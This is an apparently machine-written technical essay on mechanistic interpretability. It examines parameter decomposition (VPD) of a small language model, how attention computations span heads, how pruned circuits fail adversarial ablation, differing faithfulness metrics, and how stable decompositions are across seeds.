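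Having an AI system do the search would not make the search blind. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the IOI circuit from memory, including its main classes of heads and the numbers of two induction heads. A system that has memorized the circuit can find components to fit it, as a person can, so a convincing blind test needs a circuit absent from the system's training data.

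## A new case study of attention heads and subcomponents

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* studies a four-layer language model that has no published circuits, because VPD's developers trained it themselves. They therefore could not fit its parts to a known list of heads, as researchers can with GPT-2 small. Their case study still isn't blind, since they went looking for previous-token behaviour, which probably every language model has. But it can test whether a decomposition's units are attention heads, the usual units of hand-built analysis. Cao and colleagues took their heads from the published circuit and ranked pieces within them. Christensen and Smith could not test this at all, because their toy transformer had one head per layer.

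Most of the study concerns layer 1, which has six heads, numbered 0 to 5. In that layer, the decomposition uses 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents.

### The usual test for a previous-token head

VPD's developers measured the average attention each head puts on the previous token, separately for sequences of random tokens and for ordinary text. Random tokens have no meaningful order, so a high average on them suggests that the head responds to position. Head 1 of layer 1 was the clearest previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Many other heads, including several in the same layer, also put a substantial share of their attention there.

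Someone working by hand could give the previous-token label to head 1 alone or to several heads, as Wang and colleagues did with two heads in GPT-2 small. Average attention doesn't show whether such heads have anything in common in their weights.

The developers started with the largest subcomponents in the decomposition, query 316 and key 329. These are the two subcomponents behind the previous-token behaviour that are almost always important, and their largest weights are in head 1. Every query and key subcomponent in layer 1 spans more than one head. The developers call this weak evidence that heads share computations, because the size of the weights doesn't show what each head does with them.

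### How an attention score splits into pairs

A head's QK product is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, and so is its attention score. The developers used this to trace attention back to particular subcomponents.

Leaving out the small remainders, the query of head $h$ at the receiving token $x_i$ is $\sum_c (v_c^\top x_i)\,u_c^h$, where $u_c^h$ is the segment of the write direction that belongs to the head. The read direction $v_c$ is the same for all heads. The key at the source token $x_j$ has the same form. The dot product of two sums is the sum of all the pairwise dot products. Rotary position encoding adds a rotation $R_\tau$ that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, so the attention score is

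$$s_{ij}^h=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c^\top x_i)\,\bigl(u_c^{h\top}R_\tau\,u_{c'}^h\bigr)\,(v_{c'}^\top x_j),$$

apart from a constant scaling factor. Layer 1 has 15 × 48 = 720 such pairs. For any two tokens, the first and last factors are the same in all six heads. Heads can therefore differ in how they use a pair only through the middle factor.

One term of this sum is the pair's data-dependent interaction strength. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, each term multiplies the token's attention by a factor. If a pair contributes 1 to a source token's final score, removing it divides that token's attention, relative to the other tokens, by about 2.7, whatever the other pairs contribute.

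The static interaction strength describes a pair of subcomponents independently of any particular text. It is the middle factor at each distance, scaled by the lengths of the two read vectors. The developers choose its sign using each subcomponent's average reading $v^\top x$ on tokens where that subcomponent is important. This average can mislead if the reading is strongly positive on some tokens and strongly negative on others.

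The developers also standardise the strengths within each head. The standardised strengths show which pairs stand out within a head, but not how sharply the head attends because of them. The developers consider differences in scale between heads irrelevant because each head applies its own softmax, but scale still affects attention. A head that gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0 puts 88% of its attention on the first, while scores of 0.2 and 0 put only 55% there.

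### One pair behind recent attention in several heads

The static strength of query 316 and key 329 is highest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. The rotation makes this possible. It turns different pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so the middle factor is a sum of waves,

$$u_c^{h\top}R_\tau\,u_{c'}^h=\sum_m a_m\cos(\omega_m\tau+\phi_m),$$

with one wave for each pair of coordinates $m$. The position encoding fixes the speeds $\omega_m$, while the weights determine the heights $a_m$ and the shifts $\phi_m$. The waves can reinforce one another when the source token is one or two steps back and largely cancel further away. If the readings of both subcomponents vary little from token to token, their contribution depends mostly on distance. Two parts that are important on almost every token can thus direct attention to recent tokens whatever the text contains.

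This pattern appears in head 1 and in other heads. The developers tested it in two ways. They first removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention at each distance over a set of prompts. Removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. But query 316 interacts with other keys too, so this test removes more than one behaviour.

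The second test was more specific. The developers subtracted only the term for query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply, which shows that this term accounts for most of it in several heads.

Both tests measured attention, not the model's predictions, so they don't show how removing the pair would affect the output compared with removing head 1.

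Cao and colleagues saw a similar effect in head 4.11 of GPT-2 small. When they deleted pieces of the head to weaken its attention from "went" to "John", its attention to the previous token also fell at many other positions. So the pieces contribute to the head's general previous-token behaviour as well as to the link in the IOI circuit.

### Whether the heads move the same information

Heads that attend to the same recent tokens may copy the same or different information from them. To find out, VPD's developers compared the OV circuits of the heads in layer 1. They excluded head 4, which shows little previous-token behaviour, leaving ten pairs of heads. For each pair, they calculated the data-weighted similarity of the read subspaces and of the write subspaces, and the Frobenius cosine of the OV matrices. They used random matrices as baselines.

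Read similarities were close to or slightly below the baseline, and write similarities were close to or slightly above it. The developers describe both effects as very weak. The read subspace of head 1 overlapped with those of heads 0 and 2 about as much as random matrices would, but much less with those of the other heads compared. The OV matrices also showed little more similarity than chance, except those of heads 1 and 2, which were more alike than random matrices even though the two heads seem to write to quite different subspaces.

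The developers tentatively conclude from this that the heads read different information, perhaps because together they can carry more of it than one head could. They go further in their heading, where they call the subspaces "non-overlapping". The evidence doesn't support that for the layer as a whole. Six heads of dimension 128 fit exactly into a residual stream of dimension 768, so all six could read from perpendicular subspaces, with a similarity of 0. A similarity near the random baseline means the heads overlap about as much as unrelated heads would. Only the pairs well below the baseline suggest that heads divide the stream between them.

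The comparison also does not isolate previous-token behaviour. The developers weighted it with data from tokens where key 329 is important, but key 329 is important on nearly every token, so the filter has little effect, as they acknowledge. The similarities therefore reflect everything the heads can move, including information they copy when they attend to distant commas. Weighting each source token by the attention the pair gives it would focus the comparison on previous-token behaviour.

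These cosines all compare heads with one another, not a hand-built description with a subcomponent. The decomposition affects their values only through the choice of tokens.

### The same query with a different key

Query 316 also interacts with key 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly brackets, punctuation and line breaks, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". The static strength of this pair is greatest at longer distances. Query 316 therefore favours almost any recent token through key 329, and syntax boundaries further back through key 119. Because its role depends on the key, a label describing that role would have to name the key too.

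On the prompts the developers examined, the pair contributed substantially to most heads' attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks. Head 4 could attend to these tokens over long distances. Other heads visibly attended to them only over shorter distances, possibly because other terms in the attention score outweighed the pair's contribution. The developers did not trace what later layers do with the information, but they suggest that it helps the model close brackets, continue lists and keep track of quotations.

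Restricting the OV comparison to tokens where key 119 is important removes most of the data, so the filter is more useful for this comparison. The heads again read from subspaces that are not very similar, but the subspaces they write to are somewhat more similar than those of random matrices.

For each head, the developers also list the five value subcomponents that align best with what it reads. Two subcomponents appear in all six heads' lists. One is labeled "fires on punctuation and symbols", and the other distinguishes function words from content words. This overlap is compatible with the low read similarity because the alignment score increases with the size of a subcomponent, so a few large ones can top every list even if the heads otherwise read different things. The lists for writing differ more. Head 1 shares none of its top five output subcomponents with any other head's list,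 although the write subspaces overlap slightly more than chance. Short lists of the strongest subcomponents and comparisons of whole subspaces are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

### Detectors for "it is" and "there is"

The third behaviour is much rarer. Query 308 has a high reading on many copula verbs (verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains" that link a subject to a description), but it tends to be causally important only when a word such as "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. It is usually unimportant after "she" or "they".

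The formula for the attention score explains this difference. A query subcomponent affects attention only through its products with keys, so even a large query reading contributes almost nothing if the matching key's reading at the source token is close to zero. The developers therefore searched the static strengths for keys that interact with query 308 and found two. Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

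Both pairs direct attention from the verb to "it" in phrases such as "it is unusual", where "it" refers to nothing in particular. The pair with key 485 also handles "there is", but this pair contributes less to the "it" phrases. On one prompt, it misses the "it" in "make it probable", which the other pair detects.

Both pairs are only rough detectors. The pair with key 218 also responds to "it is mine", where "it" does refer to something, and can direct attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The developers don't know whether a larger model, or a later layer of this one, would make the distinction more accurately.

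Both interactions are strongest in head 3, with a smaller contribution in head 5. Describing the behaviour in terms of heads would therefore place it approximately, but the usual attention test would miss it because it affects too few tokens to change an average. Removing query 308 had no visible effect in the earlier ablation for the same reason. Someone working by hand would have to suspect that the model treats these phrases specially, and then build prompts that contain them.

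The spread of a value subcomponent's weights across heads can be misleading. The same four value subcomponents are the most likely to be important alongside either key, and a fifth accompanies only key 485. All five have weights in several heads, and the developers suggest that the information may pass through more than one. But a head moves information only from tokens it attends to. To the extent that these pairs direct the attention, only the segments in heads 3 and 5 can contribute, however large the others are.

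### Heads compared with pairs of subcomponents

The table shows how the three behaviours are distributed over the heads of layer 1.

| Head | Attention to recent tokens | Attention to syntax boundaries | "It is" and "there is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least weak | A few tokens back | Little or none |
| 1 | Strongest | Boundary tokens attend to themselves | Little or none |
| 2 | At least weak | Mild, very recent only | Little or none |
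| 3 | At least weak | Fewer kinds of boundary, mostly nearby | Strongest |
| 4 | Little | Many tokens back | Little or none |
| 5 | At least weak | A few tokens back | Some |

The attention test and the decomposition both show that layer 1 attends to the previous token and that head 1 does so most, but they divide the layer into different units. A head-based description treats head 1 as one unit, which includes both its attention to the previous token and its attention to syntax boundaries. The decomposition separates these two behaviours, and combines several heads' attention to recent tokens into one pair. Part of this difference arises because the hand-built analysis is so simple. Anyone who read the attention averages for the whole layer would list several heads, and a fuller analysis would probably also reveal the attention to commas and line breaks.

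Other methods also find units that span heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about 25% of its learned attention units are spread over several heads. It also notes that a single head mostly carries out induction, and leaves open why some behaviours have a dedicated head and others don't. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says that no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations that span heads, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* claims only that its decomposition of such computations is perhaps the first satisfying one.

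Another approach divides each attention head into parts. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that a head's singular vectors can line up with the features it uses, including in a model with rotary position encoding. When a head has more features of interest than dimensions, the extra features mostly align with the singular vector that has the smallest singular value, and most of the other vectors still match one feature each. This could explain how one head has several roles. But because the method treats each head separately, it would return the recent attention in layer 1 as several findings, and someone would have to recognize that they belong together.

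### Does a shared subcomponent mean a shared computation?

VPD's developers accept that weights in several heads don't prove that those heads compute something together. The sizes of query and key weights are also partly arbitrary, since only their product affects attention. Better evidence comes from the interaction strengths, which use that product, and from the loss of attention to recent tokens across heads when the developers removed the pair.

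Even so, one subcomponent may contain several separate computations. Suppose that each of the six heads had its own previous-token mechanism and that all six queries read the same direction $v$. Let $\tilde u_h$ be a write direction that is zero outside head $h$. Then

$$\sum_{h}\tilde u_h v^\top=\Bigl(\sum_h \tilde u_h\Bigr)v^\top ,$$

which is a single rank-one piece. If every mechanism were important on nearly all tokens, six separate pieces would cost about six times as much under VPD's minimality penalty as the merged one. Training would therefore favour the merger even if no head depended on any other.

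The decomposition provides evidence that the heads read a common direction, because mechanisms that read different directions would not fit into one rank-one piece. It doesn't establish that the heads cooperate. Because the heads run in parallel, any cooperation has to appear in how later layers use their combined output.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test. The second-layer heads in its model put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token, on average. Making one head attend more sharply while all the heads were active often made overall performance worse, which suggests that the heads depend on one another's exact attention patterns rather than just being imprecise. The study presents this as preliminary evidence.

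A similar test could tell us more about layer 1 than computing more cosine similarities would. Researchers could remove the term for query 316 and key 329 from one head at a time, then from several heads together, and measure the change in the model's loss each time. If the change from removing it from several heads together differed clearly from the sum of the separate changes, the heads would be contributing jointly to the predictions. If the separate changes added up to the combined one, "several previous-token heads with a common read direction" would describe the layer about as well as "one computation spread over several heads".

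## Ablation tests of short circuit descriptions

Published circuits are usually short enough to read. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit fall into seven classes. In the VPD decomposition of the four-layer model, a token position needs 205 subcomponents on average. To give a readable account of one prediction, researchers have to prune that set, and which subcomponents remain depends on how strictly they test the ones they remove.

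### Pruning for a single prediction

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes two ways to prune. Both start from one prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost". The subcomponents stay fixed while an optimiser learns new causal importances for this prompt, making them as low as possible while keeping the probability of "her" high. Predictions at other positions no longer matter, so the optimiser can discard many subcomponents that the full decomposition marks as important.

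The two methods differ in their masks. The looser method sets each mask equal to the learned importance, so the prediction has to hold under only one fixed ablation. The stricter method also uses random masks and adversarial masks, which are found by searching for ones that harm the prediction.

VPD's developers then draw the remaining subcomponents as a graph. They score the link from an earlier subcomponent $c'$ to a later one $c$ as

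$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's reading $v^\top x$ and $g$ is its causal importance. The star means that the derivative leaves out any influence that passes through other subcomponents. These scores describe small changes on one prompt. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change hardly moves it, and the link looks weaker than it is.

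### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The looser method keeps six subcomponents for this prediction and the stricter method keeps 150. The table gives the probability of the correct pronoun under each kind of mask, for this prompt and a matching one about a prince.

| Prediction | Subcomponents kept | Original model | Fixed masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
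|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways that are easy to understand. In the first, two subcomponents of the layer 0 MLP respond to "princess", and a value and an output subcomponent in layer 3 carry the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". In the second, two subcomponents of the layer 2 MLP respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With fixed masks, the six also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but random masks reduce its probability there to 0.275.

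This account fails the adversarial test, though an analyst could easily have published it. Some combination of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents almost completely removes the prediction, and random masks didn't reveal it. Pruning with random masks alone gave a graph of 14 subcomponents, which failed in the same way.

The short account is still partly right. Its six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the most strongly linked ones on the two strongest pathways of the larger graph. Removing the layer 3 output subcomponent from the original model changed the top prediction to "his", so the model uses that pathway. The two graphs agree on where the main pathways are and what they do. They disagree on the effect of ablation, because the short graph implies that everything outside the six subcomponents can be removed.

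### Why a better score than the model's is a warning sign

With fixed masks, the six subcomponents favor "her" over all other words combined by about 8.5 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 in the original model. The computation that pruning removed must therefore have reduced those odds by a factor of six overall, so a complete account of why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 has to include it.

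*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that the six subcomponents cannot suppress other pathways, which favour different words. Fixed masks switch those pathways off, so nothing has to suppress them. An adversarial search can switch them back on while leaving out whatever normally suppresses them.

The pruning objective encourages the high score because it rewards any increase in the probability of "her", up to 1, rather than closeness to the original 0.586. The larger graph also exceeds the original, reaching 1.000 with fixed masks, so a score above the original is a reason to test further but can't show which of these two graphs is better. The adversarial test does separate them. It also shows that the larger graph is incomplete, since its probability of 0.443 is below the original.

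That test searches on a single prompt, so it may exploit interference that occurs only on that prompt. It also used only four optimisation steps for the six-part graph, so a longer search might lower the score of the larger graph too.

### What changes with "prince"

The larger graphs for the two prompts share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, 44% of all those that appear in either graph. These include the pathway from the verb to the pronoun. The subcomponents that carry the information "female" appear only in the princess graph.

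The looser method again returns six subcomponents in two pathways, but the pathway from "prince" does not mirror the one from "princess". Its subcomponents respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When VPD's developers ran the princess prompt with the six prince subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They infer that the model may predict a male pronoun by default. From the princess graph alone, an analyst would probably have expected two symmetrical gender detectors. The evidence for a default is tentative because this small graph also fails the adversarial test.

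### Closing a bracket

The evidence from the second case study doesn't depend on an adversarial search. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The looser method keeps 14 subcomponents, and the stricter one keeps 158.

In the small graph's main pathway, attention in layer 2 carries information about the opening bracket to the position of "v", and MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 use it to raise the score of ">". Two of those MLP subcomponents have a large effect in the original model. Removing one lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

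In the larger graph, layer 1 also moves information from the opening bracket. It uses query 316 and keys 329 and 119, the subcomponents responsible for attention to recent tokens and syntax boundaries. That information then helps trigger a layer 2 query for opening delimiters, so the two attention layers work partly in sequence. None of the subcomponents traced in the small graph comes from layer 1.

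To test layer 1, the developers removed the graph's attention output subcomponents in that layer at "v". In the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the larger graph with adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. With fixed masks, it stayed at about 1.000, so a researcher who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that layer 1 is irrelevant to this prediction. This is stronger evidence against the looser test than the pronoun result, because the developers made an ordinary removal from the original model.

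Removing the corresponding subcomponents in layer 2 lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 but raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model could still predict a closing bracket, but not which kind. In layer 3, removing all but one of the output subcomponents lowered the probability of ">" only slightly, to 0.498. Removing the last one essentially destroyed the prediction. The developers think this subcomponent mostly sets the typical size of the activations, which many later parts of the model depend on.

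Any set that has to work under strict ablation must include such a subcomponent, even though it explains little about brackets. Some of the 158 may keep the model working in general and contribute nothing specific to the answer. An analyst could reasonably leave those out of a short explanation, as long as it doesn't claim that the model can work without them.

### Changing one subcomponent by hand

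An accurate description of a part should let people change the model predictably. The VPD paper tested this with emoticons such as ":)". It found six subcomponents in one layer 2 MLP matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon and have little or no activity on the same character elsewhere. It then edited one of them to make the model complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o".

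The edit keeps the subcomponent's read direction $v_c$ and replaces its write direction $u_c$:

$$W'=W-\left(u_c+\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)v_c^\top .$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The new write direction has a minus sign to cancel the negative sign of the reading $v_c^\top x$ on emoticons.

The developers compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on general text where the subcomponent is unimportant. When trained on ten examples, LoRA damaged the surrounding tokens less than the manual edit did, but damaged general text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures.

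The edit worked as intended, which supports the claim that the subcomponent reads the start of an emoticon. It gives less support to any account of what the subcomponent originally wrote, because the edit discards the original output direction. The developers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task that seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents, so most behaviours may be harder to isolate.

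### How well the whole decomposition holds up

All these graphs rely on an approximate decomposition. The table shows the model's loss on held-out text when the subcomponents replace the original matrices and the remainder $\Delta$ is left out. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Validation loss | Training compute recovered |
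|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Masks equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The value of 2.72 shows only that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights, since nothing but $\Delta$ was ablated. The other rows test whether the model works without the pieces marked as unimportant. A loss of 3.02 means that the correct next token gets about 27% less probability than in the original model, as a geometric average. The predictions therefore change moderately, but the original model had already reached that loss after 8% of its training compute.

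Adversarial masks do much more damage, and the damage grows with the number of search steps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The masks found after 160 and 320 steps therefore make the model far worse than uniform guessing, even though they leave every subcomponent with an importance of 1 intact.

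The developers want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal, since an unlimited search over ablations can exploit normally harmless interference from unused circuits. They propose judging robustness on the ablations people are likely to perform and the data they are likely to use. For example, someone might remove subcomponents that matter only for biology and expect the model's output on other text to stay the same. Those removals are very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated sentence, and if they did, the damage would probably affect only a few inputs.

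The developers accept that the unused circuits have some effect, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. They think the shorter description is usually worth the loss of accuracy. This standard is sensible, but the published scores don't show whether the decomposition meets it. All 128 sequences in the evaluation had to share the adversarial masks, which suggests that at least some of the faults behind the failure recur across texts. The developers say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for people to combine explanations of single prompts into broader ones.

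### Small circuits in other models

VPD's developers expect the same problem wherever researchers select parts by masking without an adversarial test. Work on models built to be easy to interpret provides independent evidence for this. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero, then pruned them to find a small circuit for each task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced much of that result and checked whether the pruned circuits match the original computation.

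One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. Pruning found a readable circuit of about ten nodes (single neurons or channels). Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed a larger circuit, but there is no reason to expect the original model to perform that task.

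The pruned pronoun circuit also works differently from the full model. In the full model, the relevant attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the head has no query or key nodes and attends to all tokens equally. The circuit still gets the right answer because the head's remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An analyst reading this circuit would find the correct head but miss how it selects the name in the full model.

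Drori tested generalisation with a simplified form of the IOI task. In a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the model has to continue with "her". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can either match the gender of the first name or use the shortcut of choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct answer almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The original model gave it an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

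Part of the explanation is the layer normalisation just before the output. Pruned circuits have smaller activations, so this step magnifies them more, and a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can then have a large effect. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing the scaling improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another. In a comment on the post, a developer of parameter decomposition suggests the more general cause is that a large network has many sets of parts whose effects cancel, so many that an optimiser can get almost any output by choosing which parts to ablate.

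Hand-built circuits are less prone to this kind of overfitting because people choose the parts using several kinds of evidence, rather than searching millions of combinations for the best score. They can still overfit, though. Even the complete IOI circuit failed the worst-case search by Wang and colleagues, which resembles adversarial masking.

### Different tests give different scores

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by ablating everything outside a circuit $C$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

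$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb E[m(C)-m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb E[m(M)-m(\varnothing)]},$$

where $m$ is the task score, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. A separate completeness test ablates the circuit itself, and a perfect circuit then scores 0 because nothing outside it can do the task. Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a different test, their removal of the same heads from the circuit and the full model.

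One test is not enough when a model has backup heads. Suppose a model has two circuits that can each do a task alone. Each has a faithfulness of 1, but removing only one changes nothing because the other takes over. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a measure called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as replacing all the candidate parts. In this example, each circuit alone scores 0 for kill, while the pair scores 1 for both measures.

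Ablation results also depend on what replaces a component's output. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how language models adapt to less common languages, found that faithfulness varied more when it replaced the outputs of attention heads with zeros than with averages. With zeros, one comparison set of heads in a Llama model had high faithfulness, but removing it did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The high score could come from redundancy, or from the removal of other heads that had been interfering with the task. Drori's circuits were usually much smaller with zero ablation, and mean ablation would have left around 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori concluded that the larger circuits might have been more faithful.

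Some findings hold across ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had to answer addition problems with one more than the correct sum. Ablating a chosen group of heads reduced its accuracy on this task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same with zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement values specific to each prompt.

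The choice of threshold can change which circuit is found, before anyone evaluates it. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that a discovered circuit may be highly sensitive to the performance measure and to how much performance loss the researcher allows. Sun avoids choosing this cut-off by scoring every connection by the effect of removing it, but still needs a threshold to decide which circuits count as the same. In a comparison of 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, requiring a correlation of 0.4 between these scores put all the kinds in one family, requiring 0.6 produced about five main families, and requiring close to 1 put each kind in its own family.

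Li and Subramani (2026) show a similar effect in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, where they combine circuits from 1,000 prompts for each task. With one search method, the heads and MLP layers that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits cover 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit. Those that appear in every prompt's circuit cover only 38.5% on average. The cut-off therefore determines whether a task seems to have one stable circuit or a small core with many variations.

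The choice of baseline can matter as much as the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. Li and Subramani also found that ablating a circuit of heads and MLP layers usually did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating the circuit for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one search method and 5.4 for the other. Their conclusions held with both zero and mean ablation. The circuits contain parts that the model needs, but it needs many of them for almost any task, and a comparison with random sets cannot show this.

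## Repeat runs and rival methods on the same weights

Training a decomposition starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If runs that differ only in their seed split the same weights in unrelated ways, one run's match with a hand-built circuit may be luck, and a mismatch is weak evidence against the circuit.

The cosine between two runs also limits how well any reference can match both. If two versions of a part have a cosine of $c$, a reference direction does best by lying halfway between them, which gives it a cosine of

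$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

with each. For $c=0.5$, this is 0.87. A less favourable case is that both versions deviate from one true direction independently. In a space with many dimensions, each then has a cosine of only about $\sqrt c$ with the true direction, or 0.71.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove the answer is right. Singular value decomposition normally returns the same pieces every time, apart from their signs, but it can't find the five parts of the five-feature toy network because that network's matrix has rank two.

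### Two runs of VPD on the four-layer model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares VPD runs with different seeds by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). It compares transcoders of the same model in the same way, including cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers.

| What the runs are compared on | MMCS between seeds | MMCS of untrained VPD |
|---|---|---|
| VPD read vectors | 0.516 | 0.130 |
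| VPD write vectors | 0.481 | 0.126 |
| VPD rank-one pieces | 0.283 | 0.012 |
| VPD groups of subcomponents | 0.318 | – |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.439 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.347 | – |
| Transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.806 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.608 | – |

Every VPD score that has a baseline is far above it but still low. The score for rank-one pieces matters most for a comparison with a circuit because it covers both what a piece reads and what it writes. Sign also doesn't affect this score, whereas the scores for single vectors are too low if the developers kept the signs.

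An average cosine of 0.283 could mean, for example, that 27% of the subcomponents recurred exactly and the rest matched only at chance level, or that every subcomponent recurred with a cosine of about 0.28. In the first case, a researcher could run VPD several times and keep the subcomponents that recur. The published averages are not enough to distinguish these cases, or to tell whether query 316 and key 329, the pair behind the previous-token behaviour, have counterparts in a second run.

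Grouping the subcomponents raises the score only from 0.283 to 0.318. If two runs differ only by a rotation of the subcomponents within the same larger part, as with the identity matrix, grouping should restore the match completely. So either the runs also differ in other ways, or the grouping procedure, which is also partly random, grouped the wrong subcomponents.

The training target seems to affect consistency between runs more than the type of method does. VPD trains on the model's final output, and its vectors recur slightly more than those of transcoders trained the same way. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output are much more consistent. VPD's developers chose not to train on hidden activations because some of that activity is interference with no effect on the output. VPD still reproduces hidden activations fairly well, with an error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 when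 they minimised that error directly.

They are unsure how much these similarities matter. Networks may learn so easily because many different solutions work, and there may likewise be many equally good decompositions. On this view, consistency is desirable, but matching the model's computation matters more. The argument is reasonable, but it weakens any test of a hand-built circuit against a single run, because a circuit that matches nothing in one decomposition might match parts of another that is just as good.

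### More capacity and different replacements

VPD is more stable in the number of parts it finds. Its developers trained it with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition, and counted those active at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. Transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of them, so their counts grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

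The main decomposition uses 9,972 subcomponents, more than any run in this test. This may be because the test's counts cover only the MLP matrices, since transcoders replace only MLP layers, or because the runs used different settings. The result shows that spare capacity doesn't increase the count, but other training choices might.

The parts themselves could also change while their number stays constant. To check for splitting, the developers looked for parts of a small decomposition with more than one match in a large one, counting two parts as a match if the cosine between their write vectors was above 0.5. They found multiple matches for 57.0% of the features in the small per-layer transcoder but for only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. Part of this gap may arise because many VPD subcomponents have no match above 0.5 at all, since the average best match between seeds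 is only 0.48. The low figure is good evidence against splitting, but it doesn't show that the larger run found the same parts.

The developers also tested whether the two kinds of method reproduce the MLP layers faithfully. When transcoders replace all four layers, each can receive either the original model's activations or the slightly wrong ones that earlier replacements produce. An accurate copy of a layer should work about equally well on both. The per-layer transcoders trained on the original activations raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but transcoders trained that way raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 on the altered ones. Transcoders trained on the altered activations also failed on the original ones, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every protocol.

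These transcoders were trained on the final output, so the test doesn't cover the more consistent kind trained on each layer's output. Still, it shows that a decomposition can score well in the setting it was trained for without reproducing each layer's computation.

### Repeat runs on two prompts

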